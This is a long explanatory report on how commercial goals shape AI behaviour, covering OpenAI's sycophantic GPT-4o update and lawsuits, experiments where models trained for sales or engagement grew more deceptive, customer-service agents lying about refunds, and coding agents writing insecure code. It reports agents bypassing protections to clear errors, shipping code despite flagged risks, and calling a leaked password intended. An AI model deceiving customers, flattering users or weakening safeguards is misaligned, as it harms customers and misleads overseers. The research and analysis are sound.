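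The rollback had been a compromise. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was among "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. Anyone who wanted to block a popular version would then have had to argue against an explicit target, though this isn't evidence that OpenAI overruled its testers again.

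### The lawsuits

Several later lawsuits accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT sycophantic, but most of their claims go beyond the April update, which was live for only a few days. Seven private suits filed in California in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o itself too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

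Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company designed sycophancy to draw users into ever deeper conversations. It quotes OpenAI's admission that the April update was "overly supportive but disingenuous", but applies those words to GPT-4o in general and to five people who used it. According to the complaint's chronology, one of the five, a teenager named Adam Raine, died before the update came out. The update therefore cannot have contributed to his death, though this does not rule out the allegation about earlier versions.

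Later that month, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demands information about sycophancy, among other things, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Uko, a reporter for Tom's Hardware, stressed that it was not a finding of wrongdoing.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The states cite the sycophancy of "some of OpenAI's models" as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). A court could find that OpenAI misled parents and never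 consider how the company tested the April update, so even a victory for the states might add little to what is known about the episode.

### What one case can prove

OpenAI's case shows that a product can do well in offline evaluations, safety checks and an A/B test and still be bad enough for its maker to withdraw it within days. Like a doctor's report of one patient's reaction to a drug, it can't show how often this happens. The case became known because the flattery was so crude that users were mocking it within days. GG was sycophantic too, but it had been the default for about a month without a comparable outcry, so the known cases may be the easiest ones to spot.

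The case is also weak evidence that companies should always follow their testers. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those, but also about 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of their 35 warnings, or 23%, would be right. Cancelling every update the testers disliked would be a mistake about three times in four, while ignoring the testers would mean releasing eight bad updates they had flagged. Holding all 35 for a few days while the testers work out what is bothering them would do much less harm than either.

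## Experiments on AI systems told to raise sales or attention

OpenAI changed several parts of ChatGPT's training at once, so we can't tell from that case how much of the flattery came from rewarding users' approval. An experiment can isolate that cause by training a model only to win over an audience and comparing its writing before and after training. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts, and concluded that competing for an audience makes models less honest. Some of their data support this, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than their headline percentages suggest.

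### How El and Zou trained their models

The researchers used two small, openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For the sales task, a model read the description of an electronics product from Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. Another task was to read a congressional candidate's biography and write a speech, and the third was to read a news article and write a post meant to get likes. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

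Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the audience. It played 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each character read two texts, commented on them and chose one. In the sales task, the characters had to buy one of the two products.

El and Zou tried two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two pitches for each product, the audience votes, and the model is then trained only on the winner. *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's comments, from which it might learn why a pitch won. They had GPT-4o check each test text for deception three times and averaged the results.

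### What the headline percentages mean

El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains and the harms are on different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so the best sales model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one. Nobody could decline to buy, so this does not mean a shop would sell 6.3% more. The harms are relative increases in shares that were small to begin with.

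| Task | Choices won by the trained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training | Number flagged out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 23, then 27 |
| Elections | 54.9% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 58, then 71 |
| Social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | 17, then 49 |

The published sales and election figures each combine results from two trained models, while the social media figures all come from Qwen trained with text feedback. In the sales task, the 6.3-point gain came from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama trained with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points in sales. In the elections task, the gain came from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2%, slightly more than the published figure.

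The rise in deceptive marketing is three or four pitches in 1,024, about half a standard error. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is about four standard errors, far too large to be explained by chance. But the same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%.

The overall pattern is better evidence than any single percentage. El and Zou made 20 comparisons, covering two models, two training methods and five kinds of harm, and the harm increased in 18. When they repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the harm increased in 13 of 20. Misrepresentation in sales pitches and populist rhetoric in speeches each rose in all eight comparisons across the two audiences. The comparisons are not independent, because different training methods share the same untrained model, but it would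 be surprising if chance alone had produced such a consistent pattern.

### Most of the sales gain did not come from detected deception

Most of the improvement must have come from something other than the extra flagged content, such as livelier writing or exaggeration that the judge did not flag. In the text-feedback version of Llama, the extra flagged pitches made up 0.32% of the total. Even if each one turned an even contest into a certain win, together they could have added at most 0.16 points to a gain of 5.9. For Qwen's social media posts, the same assumption gives a limit of about 1.6 points out of 7.5.

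If the judge is reliable, this means a company could throw out every flagged pitch and keep most of the gain. But the judge's questions were crude. For disinformation, it looked for any number missing from the source text, so it would miss an invented material and might flag a harmless figure of speech that contained a number. For sales, it assessed whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive.

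El and Zou checked the sales judge against human labels on 20 examples. It missed two of the ten misleading pitches and wrongly flagged none of the ten honest ones. But ten honest pitches are far too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that rate would account for about ten of the 23 pitches flagged before training.

### Why the instruction to stay truthful was not enough

All the models had instructions to be accurate. The sales prompt, for example, was to write a pitch that would encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". One product was a case for the Garmin Fenix 5X sports watch. Before training, the model's pitch did not mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch described "high-quality materials", a vague claim that is hard to call false. After text feedback, it described a "soft and flexible silicone material". The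 original description did not mention silicone, so the model had no basis for the claim, though it may be true.

This may have happened because the simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the original description, so they couldn't tell an invented detail from a real one. If the pitch with the invented detail won, training reinforced it, even though the prompt asked for accuracy. Nothing in the reward enforced that instruction. The instruction may still have helped, but El and Zou did not train a model without it for comparison.

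Even a slight preference for invented details is enough to make them more common. Let *p* be the share of pitches that contain one, and suppose such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. The share among the winners is then

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.6.

The first term covers pairs in which both pitches contain an invented detail. If the share starts at 2.28%, it is 2.73% among winners, so a model that copied the winners exactly would change by about as much as Llama did. El and Zou trained on a single round of choices, but an agent that keeps testing and learning could go through many. After ten rounds at the same rate, the share would be about 13%. The 60% is an assumption, and real customers might learn to distrust such pitches.

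### Shop pages written on request

A model can produce manipulative designs without special training. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people use ChatGPT to build a web page for an imaginary shoe shop. The participants then asked it twice to increase sales of one shoe or sign-ups to a newsletter. They could state the goal but not suggest specific design changes. Fourteen of the first versions had no manipulative design. After two rounds of changes, all 20 pages had at least one, with an average of five, including fake customer reviews and warnings of low stock. ChatGPT never warned anyone about these designs, and only four participants raised concerns.

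There was no comparison group that asked for two rounds of changes without a sales goal, so some of the increase might have come from adding more to the page. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with and without business goals in *Deception at Scale*. They asked four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) to write 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a shopping cart, a deals banner and a form for cancelling a membership. A third of the prompts stated no goal, a third listed nine business goals, including "Maximize conversion rate" and "Minimize shopping cart abandonment", and a third listed seven principles of usability, such as giving users clear feedback. Each model ran each prompt six times, producing 1,080 components in total.

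Annotators with backgrounds in interaction design found manipulative designs in 55.8% of the components. The share was 52.5% with no stated goal, 68.3% with business goals and 46.7% with usability principles. The increase from business goals was more than four standard errors, but the reduction from usability principles was not statistically significant. The type of component made a larger difference. All 72 deals banners had a manipulative design, compared with 5.6% of search panels.

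These percentages depend on a broad definition of manipulation. The most common technique was using colour to influence people, such as a red button meant to create urgency. Annotators also counted sign-up forms that asked for an e-mail address without showing a privacy policy, though a developer might have put one elsewhere on the page. They relied partly on the models' own explanations of their designs, which showed, for example, that a sign-up form with no close button would appear over a customer's shopping cart. A designer might reasonably dispute the overall rate of 55.8%, but the effect of the business goals is harder to dismiss because the annotators used the same definition for all three kinds of prompt.

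Neither study showed the pages to customers, so neither measured how much the designs would sell. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, though, even mild manipulation more than doubled sign-ups.

### Newer models

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first answers a neutral question about what a customer is owed, such as a refund to the original card. It then gets a private business goal that favours refusing the customer, but no instruction to lie. Another model plays the customer. The researchers count a false denial only if the model answered the neutral question correctly, so that they don't mistake ignorance for lying, and a model judge has to quote the false statement.

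GPT-5.5 did not lie in any of the scored conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8 lied in one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half and Gemini 3.5 Flash in more than a third. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that El and Zou trained, lied in about half. El and Zou's results may therefore overstate the danger with the most honest current models, but models released in 2026 are not necessarily honest.

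Among the 11 models that lied most readily, 58% of lies succeeded with simulated customers who started out trusting, compared with 18% with those who started out suspicious. Real people may behave differently, because the researchers designed the simulated customers to check fewer claims when they trusted the agent. If the pattern holds for real customers, a company with a good reputation has the most to gain from lying in a short test.

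A model that is honest about refunds may still be dishonest elsewhere. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over the price of groceries. A model judge scored their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (helpful even against one's own interest). GPT-5.5 averaged about 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 about 1.1. In one exchange, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 overstated its lowest acceptable price by about a dollar. Many people consider such bluffing a normal part of haggling, which may explain why GPT-5.5 did it here but did not lie about refunds.

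Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with profit as the only reward. The trained model got better deals for whichever side it was trained on, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the trained seller's average price exceeded the most the buyer should have paid, so buyers lost money. In an example from another version, the trained model's prices went beyond the other side's limit while its messages stayed as bland as before, so a judge that read only the messages could miss the harm.

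### Adding honesty to the goal

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. Chen and colleagues tested three such prompts on two of their models, against prompts that stated no goal.

| What the prompt asked for | Components with a manipulative design |
|---|---|
| No stated goal | 54.2% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | 48.6% |
| Follow six rules that define such designs | 45.8% |
| Respect twelve human values, such as privacy and informed consent | 38.9% |

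These differences were not statistically significant. The study had only 72 components per prompt, and by the usual rule of thumb it would have needed about 170 to detect even the largest difference reliably. The whole reduction from the human-values prompt came from Gemini, whose count of components with a manipulative design fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, while DeepSeek's count was 17 both times.

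The new prompts also replaced the business goals, so no model was asked to maximise sales while respecting human values, which is closer to what a company would want. El and Zou's prompts did combine persuasion with accuracy, but training still increased the number of misleading pitches.

Training for honesty is more promising. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, researchers had models generate several replies, then trained on the most honest ones. This significantly reduced lying under a business incentive. Training that favoured the company did not significantly increase it, which is some evidence against the idea that commercial rewards always make models less honest. But the experiments were small and used only a few open models, so they could have missed a modest increase. Training on successful deception made the remaining lies more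 effective in some conversations, but did not clearly make lies more common under the business incentive. A guardrail metric that counted lies would not detect that change.

A company could also add a penalty for deception to the reward. El and Zou suggest using their judges this way during training, but warn that individual judges can't catch every kind of harm. If the penalty applied only to invented numbers, a model could still win with invented materials, much as the agent in the earlier selection model turned to the tricks customers didn't notice.

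Deception can be reduced, at least in some models. It is less clear whether the trade-off with sales also shrinks, because none of these experiments measured how many sales a model loses when honesty is part of its goal. El and Zou's figures suggest that removing outright false claims would reduce sales only slightly, but removing subtler exaggeration might reduce them more.

### What real customers would add

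El and Zou tested one result on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from untrained Llama and one from the text-feedback version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation. The statistical test treated the choices as independent, although each person made many of them, so the result is less certain than its p-value suggests.

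The agreement supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch people will prefer, but not to measure the harm of deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. Nobody spent money or received a product, so nobody could discover that the silicone case was hard plastic and return it. Real customers can also read reviews or buy from another shop, and El and Zou accept that this might reduce the incentive to make false claims.

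A field experiment could record returns, complaints and later orders, but comparing the trained model with the untrained one would be very inefficient. Suppose 10% of buyers normally return a product, and 15% do when the pitch contains an invented detail. If training increases the share of such pitches by only 0.32 percentage points, the overall return rate rises by 0.016 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 56 million buyers in each group. Showing one group a pitch with the invented detail and another the same pitch without it would take only about 580 buyers in each.

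A company shouldn't run even the smaller test on a claim that it knows is false or can't support. It could run the test on a vague claim, such as "high-quality materials", to find out whether customers later feel misled. To verify the claim "silicone", the company only needs to check what the case is made of.

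## Security: code that works and can still be attacked

Customers can at least read an invented claim about a watch case, but ordinary use of a program seldom exposes a security hole. A program therefore needs *functional tests*, which check that it does what someone asked of it, and *security tests*, which check that it withstands particular attacks. AI coding agents now pass most functional tests, but a program can pass all of them and still be easy to break into.

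### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents write code that works but can still be attacked. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts modelled on flaws in their own companies' software. For each one, they deleted the vulnerable code from the project and had an agent write it again from a specification. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, 450 in total. The agent had to fill in the missing functions in the first, rewrite whole files in the second, and rebuild a larger part of the project, 4,120 lines on average, in the third.

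The specifications described what the code had to do but didn't mention security. Agents could run the program and write their own tests, but they couldn't see the researchers' tests, search the internet or ask anyone a question. After an agent finished, functional tests checked whether its code worked, and security tests attacked the running program.

Writing good security tests took a lot of expert work. Many of the existing tests only searched the program's text for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment containing those words. Five security experts rewrote the tests with the help of an AI model. To check the new tests, the researchers pasted the lines of each fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when the program runs, and dropped any vulnerability whose security tests then passed.

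| Agent | Code works | Code works and withstands the attacks | Share of working code that withstands the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Claude Fable 5 wrote working code for 410 of the 450 tasks, but 297 of those solutions failed the security tests. If a company had released every solution that passed its functional tests, 72% of the programs it released would have been vulnerable.

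The 72% figure can't be applied to all AI-written code, because the benchmark contains only places where the original developers had already made a mistake. The researchers also favoured large fixes in large projects when choosing from the public records. The projects' original code would score zero, so the results don't show whether agents write less secure code than people do. Code that passes may still have other vulnerabilities, because the tests cover only some attacks.

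Some failures may come from agents remembering flawed code. In 20 failed attempts by each agent, the experts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's published code, including the flaw. Those two might do better on unpublished software. Writing more of the program did not make the result less secure. GPT-5.6-Sol produced working and secure code 20.0% of the time when it filled in functions and 30.7% when it rebuilt part of the project, perhaps because the surrounding code no longer led it to the original mistake.

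### How a flaw escapes a functional test

One task was to rewrite a service that connects storage folders to a server. The specification gave the system command to run, including the folder's path, but not how to start it. Four of the six agents passed the path to the operating system as a separate item, which the system can only treat as a path. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 put the path into a line of text and passed the whole line to a command interpreter, which also runs any other commands in that line. An attacker could save a "path" that ended in their own command, and the server would run it.

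All six versions passed the same 12 functional tests. Those tests used ordinary paths, which the two methods handle the same way. Testing a thousand more ordinary paths would not have revealed the difference, and an A/B test with real customers would not have revealed it either.

An agent can test its code thoroughly and still miss such a flaw. In a task that involved importing settings from an uploaded file, Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own. While running them, it found that the program would report success after reading a corrupt file, and it fixed that. But none of the checks used a malicious file, and the program used a file reader that, by default, lets a file's contents determine what kinds of object the program creates. All four of the researchers' attacks succeeded.

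### Requirements that nobody stated

The benchmark measures whether agents meet a security requirement that nobody stated. They did so most often when the requirement was part of ordinary good programming. In tasks about memory safety, where a program might read or write outside the memory set aside for it, 34.3% of attempts were both functional and secure. In tasks where the risk was exposing private information, only 1 of 144 attempts was both.

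One of these tasks came from Syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The missing code was nine lines defining two settings, a key and its password. The specification mentioned that the tool prints its settings in its reports, but not how to label each setting for printing. All six agents copied the labels of the neighbouring settings, so the tool printed the password in reports that its users publish. Claude Fable 5 checked that the values appeared in the output and reported this as intended behaviour. The fix was to change the labels of two settings, but an agent would only know to do this if it recognised that the password was secret and thought about who would read the reports.

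The agents did follow their instructions. A good contractor might have asked whether the password should really appear, but the benchmark gave the agents nobody to ask. Companies that let agents work unattended put them in much the same position.

Wu and colleagues then reran four of the agents with one sentence added to every task, asking for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max's share rose from 22.0% to 37.6% and GLM-5.3's from 21.3% to 38.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's barely changed. The request did little or no harm to functionality, since the share of code that worked changed by at most about three points for any agent.

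For GPT-5.6-Sol, adding a sentence that asked for security cut the share of tasks that ended in working but vulnerable code from 64% to 41%. The request therefore prevented a little over a third of these failures. The agents' results on private information stayed near the bottom; a general request for security does not specify which data are secret.

### What prompts and stronger models can fix

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 live web applications built by *vibe coding*, in which a person describes what an application should do and an AI agent writes nearly all of the code. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per application, and rated two-thirds of them critical or high in severity. Only 9% of the applications had none. They did not audit comparable human-written applications, so the results are evidence that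 vulnerabilities are common in vibe-coded applications, not that agents introduce more of them than people do.

More than half of the flaws broke a rule that was necessary for safety but that the user hadn't requested. Others came from the way agents solve problems. In 100 cases, an agent removed an error by weakening or bypassing a protection. For example, one agent responded to a log-in failure by adding a second way to log in with a fixed password. A loop that keeps any change that removes the error will keep this one. In another 50 cases, the agent put off a security task and never returned to it. One application let anyone log in with only a registered e-mail address, because the agent had left the password check as a note in the code.

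To find out what helps, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each task three times in each of eight set-ups, 1,680 runs in total. The standard set-up used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and a short request in a non-expert's words.

| Change to the standard set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
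|---|---|
| No change | 25.7% |
| Ask for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Add a set of reusable security instructions | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Use a stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |
| Use a weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
| Give detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half. The difference is about four standard errors, but this overstates the certainty because the three runs of each flaw are not independent. Asking for good structure or a review had effects too small to distinguish from chance. The middle model did better than the weakest, but the strongest did not improve on the middle one.

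Detailed technical instructions made the agents' code considerably less secure. The researchers attribute this to the agents following the instructions more literally and using less of their own judgement. If so, a longer specification won't make an agent's code secure unless it includes the security requirements, and whoever writes it has to know what they are.

No set-up eliminated every flaw. If an application had six possible flaws, each with an independent 11% chance of coming back, there would still be a 50% chance that at least one did. The experiment changed only one thing at a time, so it didn't test the production request together with the security instructions, which might work better than either alone.

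In 90 of the 434 insecure runs (20.7%), the agent stated the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. As with OpenAI's testers, noticing a problem didn't stop the release. Deng and colleagues recommend blocking completion until the agent has dealt with any risk it has identified. That would take little effort, but even if it worked every time, it would only have lowered the overall rate of insecure runs from 25.8% to 20.5%, because in most of those runs the agent didn't mention the risk.

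### Training agents to plan for attacks

Training can teach agents to look for such risks. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a much less secure model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on tasks where both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden security risk. The researchers then trained Qwen in several ways, both on building web applications from scratch and on adding features to existing projects.

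| Training | Working and secure: new web applications | Working and secure: existing projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Examples of secure solutions | 27.9% | 9.3% |
| A mix that includes security planning and security testing | 32.2% | 12.7% |
| The mix, then rewards for passing tests | 33.9% | 14.0% |
| The mix, then hints about the flaw | 32.9% | 15.3% |

Training on secure solutions alone helped the model with new applications but not with existing projects, where it seems to have learned how to make features work but little about protecting them. The training mix also included exercises in working out unstated security requirements and writing tests for them. The reward method then gave the model 1 point for code that passed both the functional and security tests, and half a point for code that worked but failed the security tests. In the hint method, the model learned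 to imitate a copy of itself that had also read a description of the flaw.

The training improved results on existing projects by only two tasks in a hundred, but it carried over to some unfamiliar problems. On 78 tasks from another benchmark, all with types of flaw absent from the training, the hint-trained model wrote working and secure code for 19.2%, up from 7.7%. Its score on a standard benchmark of general programming also rose, from 60.9% to 64.7%.

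A company could still be worse off if it released everything that worked. After reward training, the model wrote working code for 51.0% of new web applications, up from 33.7%. A smaller proportion of that code was insecure, but the share of all tasks that ended in working, insecure code rose slightly, from 15.2% to 17.1%. The company would need a security test to tell which programs to hold back.

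### What a proof can guarantee

Some security goals do have such a test, and it is far stronger than trying a few attacks. *Formal verification*, the method behind the seL4 proof, shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing these proofs is ideal work for AI models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects any invalid proof, whatever comments the model adds, and the model has to try again.

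Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by *fuzzing*, or feeding software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing can try only a tiny sample of possible inputs, since even a ten-byte file could have about 10²⁴ different contents. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes.

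EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs, when run, will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check that its developers built in. The proofs hold within a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processor designs. An attack that uses something outside the model remains possible, as with the proof that Spectre got around.

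The restriction to one kind of processor is already loosening. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what two security companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete ordinary Linux program on x86, a much more widely used processor design.

The choice of property let the project cover so many libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. The people who wrote those tests had therefore already chosen what to prove, and most of it was the same for every library because almost no program is supposed to crash. The project also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in the widely used library libexpat.

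A guarantee against crashes would protect a web shop from only some dangers. Syft, for example, printed the password without crashing. In the live applications that Deng and colleagues audited, 60% of the flaws involved what users are allowed to do, how they prove their identity, or input that the program wrongly treats as instructions. Such a flaw can expose a customer's records to a stranger without causing a crash. The proofs cover memory safety best, and that is also where the benchmark's agents did best without being asked.

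### Choosing what to prove

Proofs can also cover much more specific guarantees. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved key security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and other agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof without supervision. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust.

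This division of labour is very favourable, because a person might need to check only one line for every 250 lines of proof. But the proof checker can't verify that those 26,000 lines describe what people want from a messaging app. Signal is also a helpful case because cryptographers had already precisely defined security properties like forward secrecy. Few shops have comparable definitions for their customer records.

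A test of a verified compression library shows how a correct proof can leave a gap. One of the library's main theorems, quoted on the blog kirancodes.me, states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. An AI agent testing the library ran it 105 million times over a weekend and found no memory flaws in the verified code. It found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, according to a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The theorem covers only files that the library has compressed, but an attacker can send it any file.

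Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to specify and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the experiments with coding agents support their claim. Wayne (2026), who teaches one of these methods, makes the same point in *What TLA+ can and can't check*: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

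A security property may be easy to check once someone has named it. For Syft, a tester could set an unusual password and search every report for it. Any of the six agents could have written that test in minutes if it had treated the password as a secret.

### Searching for flaws before release

AI agents can also look for flaws that nobody has specified. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using AI models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

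The audit by Deng and colleagues gives an idea of how reliable this can be. Two AI agents, each with two sets of security instructions, examined every application and produced 11,150 reports. These initial audits took an average of 39 minutes of computing per application. Merging duplicate reports left 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent checked whether each one could be exploited and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed those and confirmed 1,186, or 92%. A company that skipped the human review would have spent time on about a hundred false alarms.

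The agents also seem to have missed few flaws. Two outside experts audited 20 of the applications and found nothing the agents had missed. With a sample of 20, the rule of three means the agents could still have missed something in up to 15% of applications. On Juice Shop, a practice program with a known list of flaws, the agents found 95.7% of the flaws.

Asking an agent to review its changes lowered the rate of returning flaws by only two points, but agents with specific security instructions found six flaws per application in code that other agents had written. The instruction to look for attacks probably matters more than the additional review. Using a different model may help too. Wu and colleagues found that for 44% of tasks, at least one of their six agents produced secure, working code, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. A company could not have known in advance which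 agent to trust on which task, but a second model would sometimes catch what the first one missed.

A shop could have one agent write a new checkout page and another attack it before any customer sees it, although by Herley's argument, finding nothing would not prove the page secure. The shop should hide the attacking agent's tests from the writing agent, which may otherwise learn to pass those tests rather than write secure code. Attackers can use similar tools, so if the shop doesn't search its own code, they may find its flaws first.

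### Who might attack, what to protect and how much risk to take

Whether something counts as a flaw can depend on who might attack. One of the benchmark's tasks came from LocalAI, a program that runs AI models on a server. It fetches whatever is at an address the user gives it, and all six agents wrote code that would also fetch private files from the server's own disk. That might be harmless on a laptop with one user, who could open those files anyway, but it exposes them if strangers can reach the server. Because the code is the same in both cases, an agent that reads only the code can't tell whether this is a flaw. Someone has to tell it where the program will run and whom the company distrusts, which for a shop might include its own staff.

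The company also has some choice in what to protect. An agent will probably guess that card numbers are secret, but it may not guess that past orders are. A customer who has bought a pregnancy test may care more about keeping that private than about a card number, since the bank can replace the card. An agent could draft a list of all the data the shop stores and who may see each item, for a manager to correct and approve. This would be a small version of what Google DeepMind's system did for Signal. Each line of the approved list could then become a security test.

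Security also requires deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose a search finds six flaws the day before a sale. Experts can say which are real, and they largely agree. The two reviewers in Deng and colleagues' study had an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But whether to postpone the sale depends, as in the earlier breach example, on how likely an attack is and how much it would cost, which no functional test, security test or proof can measure. The manager would also have to decide how much risk to take with other people's money.

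## Design quality: automated judges compared with professional designers

When professional designers choose the better of two screens, their agreement score is about 0.25. The equivalent score was 0.87 for the two researchers who reviewed the security flaws in vibe-coded applications. The designers' low agreement limits how accurate an automated judge of design can be. It also makes the judge's mistakes hard to identify, because one designer may reject a verdict that another would have given.

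### How far designers agree

In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers compared the same 600 pairs of phone screens. The AI models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the screens, four for each of 100 written descriptions. The designers had to choose one screen from each pair, with no ties, and rate it "better" or "much better" than the other.

On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of the pairs. Two people tossing coins would agree on 50%. *Krippendorff's alpha* takes this into account by comparing the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

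alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.376/0.5 ≈ 0.25.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If every pair had divided the designers to the same degree, 62.4% would mean a split of about 15 to 5. So most designers typically shared a view, but a large minority rejected it.

Agreement among designers was highest on forms, at 72%, and fell to 54–57% on login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of terms. Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more when a screen has a clear structure and one main action. The example shop's checkout page is mostly a form, so designers might agree about it more than about most screens.

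Some of the disagreement may be noise. The researchers noticed designers changing their answers while deciding, and no designer judged the same pair twice, so we don't know how consistent each one was. The two screens in many pairs may also have differed very little, since both followed the same description. The designers also used the scale very differently. One chose "much better" for 94% of the pairs and another for fewer than 1%.

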